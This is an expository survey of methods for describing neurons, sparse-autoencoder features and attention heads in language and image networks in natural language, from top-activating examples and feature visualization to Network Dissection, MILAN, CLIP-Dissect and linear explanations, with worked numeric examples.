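# Describing neurons and other components of neural networks in natural language

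## What in a network is being described, and what does a description claim?

A neural network is a long calculation whose constants come from training rather than from a programmer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how such a calculation arrives at its results. One of its oldest methods is to describe in words what each part of the network does. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) give "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as example descriptions of single neurons in a language model. One reason to want such descriptions is oversight. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model may go through reasoning steps that never appear in its text, so anyone who wants to check those steps has to look inside the model. A network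 can have many parts to describe. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons, and another language model, GPT-4, wrote descriptions for them in 2023.

### From a token to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score for every token that might come next. Take the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a good model continues with "Austin". The first step replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. From then on each token position has a running total of its own. Every layer computes something from the totals and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any one position, layer i changes it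 as follows:

r(i) = r(i−1) + attention output + MLP output

The attention output is the sum of the outputs of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. For a given position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones. It extracts a small vector from the residual stream at each of these positions, adds the vectors up according to the weights, and maps the sum back to the size of the stream. Separate matrices determine which positions the head draws on and what it takes from them. In the Dallas prompt, only attention heads can bring information about "Dallas" to the last position, "is", where the model has to produce the answer.

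The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which gives one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model also rescales the stream before each step, but the formulas below omit the rescaling and write x for the rescaled stream.

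### Neurons, plain and gated

A neuron is one coordinate of the MLP's hidden layer. In older transformers it computes

a = f(w_in · x)

and adds a · w_out to the residual stream. The dot product measures how far x points in the direction of the fixed vector w_in. The function f is a simple bend such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result a is the neuron's activation, and w_out is its output vector, which stays the same on every input. A ReLU neuron can therefore do only one thing to the stream, in varying amounts. The MLP's whole output is the sum of these additions over all its neurons, of which there are typically four times as many as the stream has coordinates.

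Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior, so the stream's individual coordinates have no special significance. The hidden layer is different because f acts on each coordinate separately, so a rotation would change the result. This gives some reason to expect a single neuron to be worth describing, but no guarantee.

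Most current models use a gated design instead. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families with the common variant, SwiGLU. Here each neuron has two input vectors:

a = SiLU(w_gate · x) · (w_up · x)

SiLU(z) is z / (1 + e^(−z)). It is nearly z for large positive z and nearly zero for large negative z, and in between it dips to about −0.28. The first factor therefore behaves like a gate that is either open or almost shut. When the gate is open, the activation has the same sign as w_up · x, which can be positive or negative.

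Suppose a neuron's gate opens on names of American cities, and its w_up points towards Texas and away from California. On "Dallas", the dot product is 4 for the gate and 3 for w_up. SiLU(4) is about 3.93, so the activation is about 11.8. On "Fresno", the dot products are 4 and −3, so the activation is about −11.8 and the neuron subtracts the same vector that it added for "Dallas". On a word that isn't a city, the gate's dot product might be −4. If the other is still 3 or −3, the activation is only about 0.2 in size, and the neuron adds or subtracts very little. "Texan cities" would correctly describe this neuron's positive activations but omit its negative activations on Californian cities.

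Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, add that flipping the signs of both w_up and w_out leaves a neuron's behaviour unchanged. Which side counts as positive is therefore an accident of training, so there is no reason to describe only that side. Arora and colleagues accordingly write L23/N8079− for neuron 8079 of layer 23 when its activation is negative. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, calls each sign a "pole".

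*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines a neuron in Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so its positive activations can come only from the shallow dip of SiLU below zero. Somebody who collected the inputs with the highest activations would see only this residual activity and miss the inputs that open the gate.

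### Other things one can describe

In a convolutional image network, a channel is the usual counterpart of a neuron. The network applies the same small filter at every place in the image, so a channel produces a map of activations, with high values wherever the filter's pattern appears. Some researchers compare that map with the image pixel by pixel, while others reduce it to one number per image. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as anything that produces a single number for an input, including neurons, channels and arbitrary directions in a layer's activations. Attention heads don't fit this definition because a head produces a pattern of weights and a vector. Descriptions of heads tend to name an operation, such as attending to the adjacent token or copying an earlier word.

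A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. The best-known case, retold in Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One hypothesis about the cause, called superposition, is that a network has more concepts to store than neurons, so it stores them as overlapping directions, and each neuron takes part in many. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other ways a neuron could become polysemantic, though people often treat superposition and polysemanticity as the same thing. For instance, a network might store its concepts along directions that do not overlap but do not line up with the neurons. Researchers have disagreed again since October 2026 about how common polysemantic neurons are and whether superposition explains them.

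If concepts do lie along directions that cut across neurons, one can try to find the directions. The usual device is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions out of a large stock. Given an activation vector x, it computes

f = g(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

where W_enc is a matrix, the two b's are constant offsets, and g is ReLU or something similar. Each entry of f is the activation of one feature. A second matrix holds one direction per feature, and the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its activation, should come close to x. Training penalises two things, a poor reconstruction and too many active features, though some later versions simply fix the number that may be active. A common size is sixteen thousand features or more for a single layer. A feature resembles a plain neuron in form: it has an input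 vector, an activation that with ReLU is never negative, and a fixed output direction. But it belongs to the second network and not to the model itself, and the reconstruction always leaves an error that no feature accounts for.

To learn how any of these components affects the output, researchers intervene on it. Ablation replaces the component's activation with zero or with its average over a dataset. Zero is simpler, but the component may rarely take that value, and then later layers receive input unlike anything from training. Steering raises or lowers the activation, either by multiplying it by a chosen factor or by holding it at a high value, to see which way the output moves.

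### Firing, effect and role

Even for the invented neuron's positive side, "Texan cities" is an incomplete description, because it covers only when the neuron fires. Suppose the neuron's output vector has a dot product of 0.2 with the unembedding vector of "Austin". At an activation of 11.8, the neuron then adds about 2.4 to the logit of "Austin", ignoring the final rescaling, which makes that token about ten times likelier relative to any token whose logit has not changed. Saying that the neuron promotes "Austin" is a claim about its effect. A further claim is that the model relies on this neuron to get from Dallas to Austin when it answers the question about the capital. This claim concerns the neuron's role in a computation, which is always relative to some task.

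Most published descriptions cover only when a neuron fires. Oikarinen and colleagues study descriptions meant to approximate, in words, the function from input to activation, and they treat descriptions of output as a different problem. Readers easily confuse the two kinds of description. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons for both firing and causal effect. The descriptions predicted firing poorly, and there was little or no evidence that the neurons had a causal effect on the concepts named.

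The firing claim can be true and the effect claim false. Our neuron might respond to Dallas, Houston and El Paso, as described, while its output vector promotes "Cowboys" and "Rangers" but not "Austin". *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) shows a real feature that is active mainly on sentences about business competition and promotes "war". The two are related (trade war, bidding war), but neither is enough to guess the other. For some features, the activating tokens and the promoted tokens do overlap. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) measures this with an input score, the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also among the tokens its direction most promotes.

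Conversely, the neuron might raise "Austin" whenever it fires, but fire as readily on "Stone Cold Steve", the start of a wrestler's name, as on Texan cities. A researcher who had looked only at geographical text would miss this. Shone and Dunlap's neuron with the negative gate is similar. It adds "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description doesn't mention John because it covers only the firing.

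Even if the neuron fires on Texan cities and raises the probability of "Austin", it may play no role in answering the question. A neuron adds its output vector at the position where it fires, so when this one fires on "Dallas", it makes "Austin" more likely as the word directly after "Dallas". But the answer comes from the last position, and ablating the neuron won't change it unless some attention head carries the information there. Even then, other neurons might do the same job well enough that ablating this one has little effect.

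Conversely, a neuron can strongly affect the answer without directly promoting "Austin". It might add a direction that stands for Texas at the position of "Dallas"; a head then copies that direction to the end of the prompt, and a neuron in a late layer turns it into "Austin". Comparing the early neuron's output vector with the vocabulary might reveal nothing of interest, yet ablating the neuron could make the model name another state's capital. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "locality bias" for the assumption that a unit's behaviour at the token where it fires is enough to describe it. They tested this assumption on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by tracing the activations of 128 random neurons per layer back to the input tokens. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's firing only in the first three layers. On the output side, the neuron in the earliest layer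 that contributed most to the next token was at an earlier position more than half the time.

A description of when a neuron fires can be wrong, or merely unhelpful, even if the neuron's role has been identified correctly. Arora and colleagues traced the Dallas question through the same model and sorted the neurons that mattered into groups, one of which they named "say Austin". One of the three neurons in that group has the automatic description "words ending in 'un'". Steering the whole group changed the model's top answer in the way the group's name suggests, though this does not settle what that one neuron contributes. Still, a search of a catalogue of descriptions for Texas, capitals or Austin would have missed this neuron.

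## How do people work out by hand what a unit does?

To describe a unit by hand, a researcher usually starts by running the network on a dataset of thousands or millions of inputs and recording the unit's activation on each. The researcher then reads the inputs with the highest activations, called the unit's top-activating examples. These often have something obvious in common, such as naming Texan cities, and this becomes the first guess. The researcher next looks at inputs that excite the unit only moderately or push its activation below zero, which may lead them to broaden the guess or reject it. With an image network, the researcher can also generate an image that drives the activation as high as possible. Finally, the researcher tests the guess on new inputs, some that should excite the unit and some that should not. Few studies include all these steps, and how interpretable neurons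 seem depends a good deal on which steps the researchers skip.

### The sentiment neuron

One of the best-known neurons was found in a different way. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, an older design that processes text in order and carries forward a state of fixed size, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. They trained it only to predict the next byte, roughly the next character. They then fitted a simple classifier to tell positive from negative reviews using the network's 4,096 units, with a penalty that pushes most of the classifier's weights to zero. When they inspected the weights, they noticed one unit that tracked sentiment by itself. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on this unit alone was right 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together.

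Radford and colleagues also tested how the unit affects the network's output. They fixed its value while the network generated new reviews, which were mostly positive at 1 and mostly negative at −1, though some of the negative reviews contained positive sentences. But their method depends on labelled data for a concept, so it can't find a neuron for something nobody thought to label.

### Images made to order

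Top-activating examples need no labels, but they can leave it unclear which part of an image a neuron responds to. If a neuron's top images all show birds against the sky, the neuron may be responding to the birds or to the sky. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) recommends building an image from scratch to separate what causes the activation from what tends to appear alongside it. The method starts with random noise and calculates, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the activation. It then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats.

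Without any constraint on the image, this method produces fine-grained noise that excites the neuron strongly but shows nothing recognisable. One remedy is to blur the image at each step or penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, although this also suppresses real edges. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive such changes can build up. A third is to search only among images that a generative model can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it is hard to tell which details come from the neuron and which from the generator.

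Optimisation also tends to give a single extreme example. For one neuron, Olah and colleagues got an image with eyes and downward curves, which suggested the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimised several images at once, also favouring differences between them. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the better guess was that the neuron responds to fur texture. Real images that activated the neuron broadly supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The same method showed that the neuron mentioned earlier responds to both cats and cars. Optimisation is less suited to text because one can't change a word slightly, as one can a pixel, and most work on language models has relied on real examples.

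### The whole range of activations

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) used both real and optimised images to study CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match images from the internet with their captions. They concentrated on a late layer of the half that processes images, where some neurons respond to a subject in almost any form. One fires for Spider-Man in costume, drawings of spiders and a picture of the word "spider". Of 50 neurons they checked, they judged 76% (±12 points) interpretable. Another 18% were polysemantic but had recognisable parts, and they could not yet make sense of the remaining 6%.

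They studied a neuron for Donald Trump most closely. They divided its range of activations, from most negative to most positive, into equal bands and searched for images to fill each one. Images in the extreme bands were so rare that they had to check millions to find enough. A person then sorted about 650 images into categories without seeing the activations. Over 90% of the images with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. Images of his associates, such as Mike Pence, produced weaker activations. Images of rappers, the video game Fortnite and symbols of black and gay rights produced the most negative activations.

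That last category contained only four images, so Goh and colleagues ran another small test, which the prediction could have failed. They took the top ten image-search results for "black rights" and for "gay rights" before looking at any activations. Most of the new images had activations three to six standard deviations below zero.

The bands show how many of the images at a given activation fit the description. They give little information about how many fitting images the neuron misses, because pictures of a rare subject are hard to find among the huge number of images with activations near zero. To find out how many it misses, researchers have to pick images by subject first and then measure the activations, as Goh and colleagues did with photographs of eleven public figures giving speeches.

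Weak activations also make it harder to decide what a neuron's subject includes. Cammarata describes a language-model neuron that responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other sea voyages and the steam engines of the period. Someone who reads only the top examples would describe it as "the *Titanic*", while someone who also reads weaker ones might write "voyages and steam technology" or conclude that the neuron has two subjects.

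Researchers also used their interpretations of neurons to predict what CLIP would do. One neuron responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, so they laid dollar signs over 1,000 photographs. A classifier built on CLIP labelled 36% of them as piggy banks. When they used the word "trash", which they found in the same way, it labelled 95% as waste containers. These results fit their interpretations, but writing on a photograph changes the activity of many neurons at once, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of any one neuron.

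According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, yet the researchers never found a San Francisco neuron. Even a complete catalogue of neuron descriptions might therefore omit things the network can do.

### Transformer neurons

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) carried out the first large manual study of neurons in a transformer's MLP layers, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They call a neuron's input vector a key and its output vector a value. They sampled 160 of their model's 65,536 neurons, ten from each of its 16 layers. For each sampled neuron, they computed the activation on every opening stretch of every sentence in the training data and kept the 25 stretches with the highest activation. Graduate students in natural language processing then wrote down any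 pattern that occurred in at least three of the 25.

The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the examples. In the lower nine layers, most patterns were superficial. One neuron in layer 1 fired on text ending in "substitutes". In higher layers, more of the patterns were topics, such as television shows for a neuron in layer 16. A separate test on 1,600 neurons supported this difference, because deleting the last token of an example changed the activation less in the upper layers, where the exact final word should matter less.

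Geva and colleagues also compared what makes a neuron fire with what the neuron does. They checked whether the token that its output vector promotes most is the token that comes next in its top example. In the first ten layers, it almost never was. In higher layers, the tokens matched for up to 3.5% of neurons, which is low but thousands of times the rate expected by chance (0.0004%).

The figure of 3.6 patterns per neuron is harder to interpret. The patterns could be unrelated, or parts of one broader pattern that the student didn't see. Only one student read each neuron's examples. The requirement of three examples assumes that randomly drawn sentences would rarely share a pattern that often, and a study published a few months later gives some reason to doubt this.

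### An illusion in BERT

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) applied the usual procedure to unit 221 of BERT, a language model from Google. They ran the model on questions from the website Quora and looked at the sentences that most activated the unit. These were questions about the meaning of songs. When they used sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples were about historical events and mostly began with a date. In the top examples from novels, characters were taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Someone who saw only one of these sets could have confidently described the unit in a way that didn't fit the other two.

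To see how general this was, they showed people sets of ten sentences without saying how each set was chosen. A set contained the top examples for one of 25 units, the top examples for one of 33 random directions (arbitrary weighted mixtures of all the units), or sentences picked at random. Two people judged each set.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Both people saw a pattern | Only one did |
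|---|---|---|
| A unit's top examples | 80% | 8% |
| A random direction's top examples | 82% | 18% |
| Random choice | 14% | 38% |

At least one person saw a pattern in about half of the random sets. One person recorded 0.56 patterns per set and another recorded 1.6. But imagination can't explain the whole result, because patterns were far more common in the top examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the rest to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the furthest sentences in almost any direction tend to come from one cluster and resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so a different cluster lies furthest out in each. A few odd sentences also recur. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 of the 768 units. Leaving out the most unusual 10% of sentences did not remove the illusion.

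A clean pattern among a unit's top examples is weak evidence that the network uses the unit for that pattern, since a random direction produces clean patterns just as often. The units may still have some stable meaning. When the researchers sorted sentences into five bands by activation, the frequency of some words rose or fell steadily from band to band in all four datasets. This was true of about 1.6% of the pairs of a unit and a common word, far more than chance would produce. Reading the top ten sentences is a poor way to find such trends, because the sentences may share many other properties.

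The result also may not apply directly to MLP neurons, because the units in this study are coordinates of the residual stream after BERT's last layer. It is not very surprising that these did no better than random directions. In image networks, Olah and colleagues and Goh and colleagues both report that neurons make sense more often than random directions do, but they base this on experience rather than measurement. Geva and colleagues did not include random directions in their annotation, so we can't tell from it how much of the pattern-finding was specific to neurons.

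### Scoring neurons and features

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried to set a stricter standard. They trained a small transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, and a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on those neurons' activations. One of the researchers then scored a mixture of neurons and features without knowing which was which. Because top examples can make a polysemantic unit look simple, he saw examples from 11 equal bands between zero and the unit's maximum. He formed one interpretation of the whole unit and scored how well a given band fitted it, with up to 14 points:

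- 3 for his confidence in the interpretation
- 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fitted it
- 3 for how well the tokens the unit promotes fitted it (an imperfect fit could earn one extra point if the tokens that didn't fit had clearly weaker effects)
- 3 for how specific it was

The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. One neuron in this model responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One feature fires on DNA sequences and promotes tokens such as "AGT", and ten randomly chosen examples of its strong activations were all DNA. Even for features, the lower bands fitted the interpretations less well than the higher ones.

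The two studies asked for different things, which may be why this result seems to contradict the finding that every neuron has a recognisable pattern. Geva's students could list several patterns per neuron and saw only its strongest examples, whereas the score out of 14 is higher when a single interpretation also holds at weaker activations. The models also differed, and a one-layer network with 512 neurons may have neurons that are unusually hard to interpret. The comparison slightly favoured the features, because the scorer was one of the researchers, and they had already set aside 460 features (about 11%) that never fired or fired extremely rarely. These details probably don't explain a gap between 0 and 12, but the gap may be narrower in other models. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) has the opposite conclusion in its title.

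### The cost

More careful reading takes more time per unit. Bricken and colleagues call their method labour-intensive, and they scored only 412 bands from 162 neurons and features. Geva and colleagues covered a quarter of one percent of their model's neurons. Describing every neuron in GPT-2 XL would mean reading 7.7 million pieces of text at their rate of 25 per neuron, or labelling about 200 million if each neuron got as many as the Trump neuron did. To compare neurons and features on a larger scale, Bricken and colleagues had Anthropic's language model Claude write the descriptions from the examples.

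## How is a unit in an image network matched to words?

Researchers could automate part of this work early for image networks, because large sets of labelled images already existed. If people have marked which pixels of a photograph show a lamp, a program can check whether a unit is active on those pixels and not elsewhere. Later methods need fewer labels and give richer descriptions, but they rely on other trained models to recognise what an image shows.

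### Overlap with labelled regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) merged several labelled datasets into one called Broden. It covers more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes, and most of its labels mark which pixels show the concept.

To label a unit, they run the network on Broden and collect the unit's activation maps. They choose a threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. They then enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold, which gives a mask M. Broden supplies a mask L for each concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two:

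IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The bars denote the number of pixels, and the sums run over all images with labels of the relevant kind. Suppose a unit is active on 200 pixels, 300 pixels show lamps, and 100 pixels are in both groups. The union contains 200 + 300 − 100 = 400 pixels, so the IoU is 100/400 = 0.25.

The unit's label is the concept with the highest IoU, as long as this is above 0.04. In the lamp example, 20 shared pixels would be enough (20/480 is about 0.042), even though 90% of the unit's active pixels would show something else. But even a unit that is active only on sky may score low, because its mask is so small. If the mask covers a tenth of the sky in the dataset, the IoU is 0.1. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of labelled units but not which networks had more of them.

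They tested the labels on AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they had trained to recognise places. Raters saw the 15 image patches that most activated a unit and decided whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of those written by people, partly because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that such layers detect. These percentages cover only units that people had already described.

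Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are easier to label than mixtures of units. They randomly rotated the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, making each new unit a mixture of the 256 old ones. The next layer could undo the rotation, so the network lost no information, but the number of different concepts that matched at least one unit fell by 80%. Bolukbasi and colleagues found no such advantage for the units of BERT, but those were coordinates of the residual stream. Their test also let people name any pattern they saw in BERT's sentences, whereas a unit in AlexNet had to match one of Broden's concepts.

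### Formulas instead of single labels

Some units respond to more than a single label can describe. Network Dissection labels one unit in a scene-recognition network "bullring", with an IoU of only 0.05. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, allowed descriptions that combine Broden's concepts with AND, OR and NOT. There are too many formulas to try them all, so they used a beam search, which repeatedly combines the ten best formulas so far with further concepts and keeps the ten best results. The ten-concept formula for the "bullring" unit includes several kinds of sports field and court but excludes football fields, and its IoU is 0.17.

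Across the layer's units, the average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten. Some rise was inevitable because the longer formulas include the shorter ones. The formulas are more useful for distinguishing broad units from polysemantic ones. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. They had to look at images to decide this, because a formula such as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" can read like a random list even though the unit responds to vertical rails, which have no label in Broden. Other formulas narrow a concept, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

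A beam search can miss the best formula because it may drop a shorter formula that the best one builds on. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) introduces a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU. This search doesn't help when the dataset has no label for what the unit detects.

### The most specific caption

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues did away with the fixed vocabulary in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). Their method, MILAN, represents a unit by the 15 images that activate it most, with masks marking the active regions. They collected such sets for about 20,000 units from seven networks and asked three people to describe what the regions in each set had in common. They then trained two models on the answers. One estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would give description d for a set of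 regions E. The other estimates p(d), the probability that a person would give that description for any unit at all. MILAN generates 50 likely descriptions and chooses the one with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

where λ is 0.2. The second term favours descriptions that fit this unit in particular. One of their units is active on grass near animals but not on other grass. Suppose the first model gives "grass" a probability of 0.10 and "grass near animals" 0.04, so that plain captioning would choose "grass". If the probabilities for units in general are 0.05 and 0.0001, the scores are about −1.70 and −1.38, and the more specific description wins.

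To test MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues left one network out of the training data and compared the generated descriptions of its units with ones people wrote. They used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. On AlexNet, MILAN scored 0.38, plain captioning 0.34, Network Dissection 0.24 and the logical formulas 0.01. MILAN also made some odd errors, such as describing a unit that responds partly to musical instruments as "noodle dishes".

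Similarity to people's descriptions may be a poor test of these methods. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, found that describing every unit in this dataset with the word "depictions" gave a higher similarity than any of the methods did. They suspect that people disagreed so much about the units that a vague word matched best.

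An experiment by Hernandez and colleagues that doesn't depend on wording gives better evidence for MILAN. They trained a classifier on images, half of which had the correct class name written in a corner, then tested it on images with random names, where its accuracy was 58.8%. MILAN described 300 of the 1,024 units they examined as responding to text. They ranked these units by how little the classifier relied on them for ordinary images, and deleting 13 raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. Applying the same procedure to all units, regardless of description, raised it by less than one point.

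### Labels from CLIP

MILAN still needs thousands of descriptions written by people. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) instead uses CLIP, the model in which Goh and colleagues studied neurons for Spider-Man and Donald Trump. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors that have a high dot product when they match, so it can rate how well each word in a list fits each image in an unlabeled dataset. The default list contains 20,000 common English words.

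The method averages a unit's activation map into one number per image and looks for the word whose ratings best match these numbers. How one measures the match makes a large difference. Oikarinen and Weng tried plain cosine similarity, which performed badly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. Their preferred score for a word t is

Σ log(1 + m(x) · (p(t | x) − 1)) − λ log p(t)

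where the sum runs over the images x. Here p(t | x) is the probability that CLIP assigns to the word when choosing among all the words for that image. The number m(x) is the assumed probability that the image is a true example of what the unit detects. It falls from 0.998 for the image with the highest activation to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all others, which therefore add nothing to the sum. If the word doesn't fit the hundredth image at all, the expression inside the logarithm is 0.03 rather than 0, so one mismatch lowers the word's score without ruling it out. The last term, with λ set to 1, penalises words that fit many units in the layer.

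Labels for neurons in a classifier's final layer can be checked, because each neuron there stands for a known class. When Oikarinen and Weng used the 1,000 class names as the word list for ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the method chose the right name for 95% of the neurons, compared with 15.9% for cosine similarity. Hidden units have no official names and are harder to label. For 500 randomly chosen hidden units, the descriptions were a good match for 65.5% on average.

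CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN and more than four hours for Network Dissection. It can also name things that are missing from the images. Using a dataset without any dogs, it identified the right breed for 46 of 118 final-layer neurons that detect dog breeds. Network Dissection cannot do this, because the IoU with an absent concept is zero. However, CLIP-Dissect averages the activation map, which discards where in the image the unit is active and makes small or simple patterns harder to identify. The method is also limited by what CLIP can recognise, which Oikarinen and Weng expect to matter for specialised material such as astronomical images.

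### Writing candidates and testing them

A list of 20,000 words still mostly limits descriptions to single words. Describe-and-Dissect, the method of Bai and colleagues, needs neither a word list nor human-written descriptions of units. It adds crops of the image regions where a unit is active to the dataset, and a captioning model describes the images that most activate the unit. GPT-3.5 Turbo then summarises what the captions have in common as five candidate descriptions.

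The last step puts the candidates to a test. An image generator makes ten new pictures for each one, and the method runs them through the network. If the unit really detects snow rather than something that often appears with it in photographs, new pictures of snow should activate it too. Each candidate's score is

(5 − rank) × similarity

where the rank is 1 for the candidate whose best five pictures activate the unit most strongly. The similarity is the average match, according to CLIP, between its pictures and the unit's real top images. This automates a simple version of testing a guess on new inputs, and AI agents can plan longer series of such experiments.

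Bai and colleagues asked paid raters to compare four methods' descriptions of units from four layers of ResNet-50. On a scale from 1 to 5, Describe-and-Dissect averaged 4.15, and raters chose its description as the best 51% of the time. CLIP-Dissect came second with 3.67 and 23%. In a separate comparison, the test with generated pictures raised Describe-and-Dissect's average rating only from 3.84 to 3.97.

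The raters saw only ten top images per unit, so a high rating means that a description fits those images. The description may not reflect what the unit does in normal use. When Bai and colleagues applied their method to a network that classifies satellite photographs, it labeled 42% of the units in one layer "fishing". Deleting all of these units did not change the accuracy on any class. They described the units using a dataset that included ordinary photographs as well as satellite images, so the label may describe pictures that the network would never have to classify.

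### The whole activation range

All these methods describe a unit's strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect this leaves out. They ablated each unit of ResNet-50 in turn and recorded the change in the network's accuracy and error on 50,000 images. The 15 images with the highest activations, the number MILAN uses, accounted for an average of 0.26% of a unit's total effect. The top 100, as in CLIP-Dissect, accounted for 1.5%, and the top tenth of all images for 31%. Strongly activating images have a larger effect than the average image, but there are too few of them to account for most of the total.

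La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, had already extended logical formulas to weaker activations by dividing a unit's range into parts and finding a formula for each. With five parts, a unit can end up with 15 concepts, which Oikarinen and Weng consider hard to follow. They instead predict the activation on an image x as a weighted sum:

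s(x) = w₁ · p(c₁ | x) + w₂ · p(c₂ | x) + …

Each p(c | x) is the probability that image x shows concept c. It comes either from existing labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. A regression on the unit's full range of activations finds promising concepts. It penalises large weights so that most become zero. A second search then adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stops sooner if the next one would improve the predictions too little.

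The explanation of one unit begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. For an image with a 90% chance of showing skis and a 10% chance of showing a sled, these terms add up to about 2.5. The same unit responds more weakly to dogs and similar animals, and descriptions based on its top images miss this.

To compare methods, Oikarinen and Weng had a different SigLIP model predict each unit's activations on 10,000 new images, using only the unit's description. The table shows how well the predictions correlated with the real activations of units in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer, next to the ratings Bai and colleagues collected for the same network.

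| Method | Average rating on top images (1 to 5) | Correlation across all test images |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 0.12 |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 0.09 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 0.19 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | not tested |
| Linear Explanations, from labels | not tested | 0.29 |
| Linear Explanations, from SigLIP | not tested | 0.38 |

The last two methods have an advantage here because they can use several concepts and choose them to predict activations, but their descriptions are still far from complete. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced each unit's activation with the predicted one and measured how well this preserved the network's behaviour. On a scale where always predicting the unit's average activation scores 0 and perfect predictions score 1, the best version of their method scored 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.02.

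### Attention heads in CLIP

An attention head outputs a vector, so one can't simply look for the images that activate it most. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, found a way around this for versions of CLIP that process images with a transformer. CLIP's final vector for an image is the sum of what the layers add to the residual stream, converted by a matrix P into the space that images and texts share. Apart from a rescaling step, a single head directly contributes

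c = Σ α(i) · P W z(i)

where i runs over the patches into which the model divides the image. The vector z(i) represents a patch, α(i) is the attention weight on it, and W is the head's own matrix. Since c lies in the shared space, one can compare it directly with the vector of any text.

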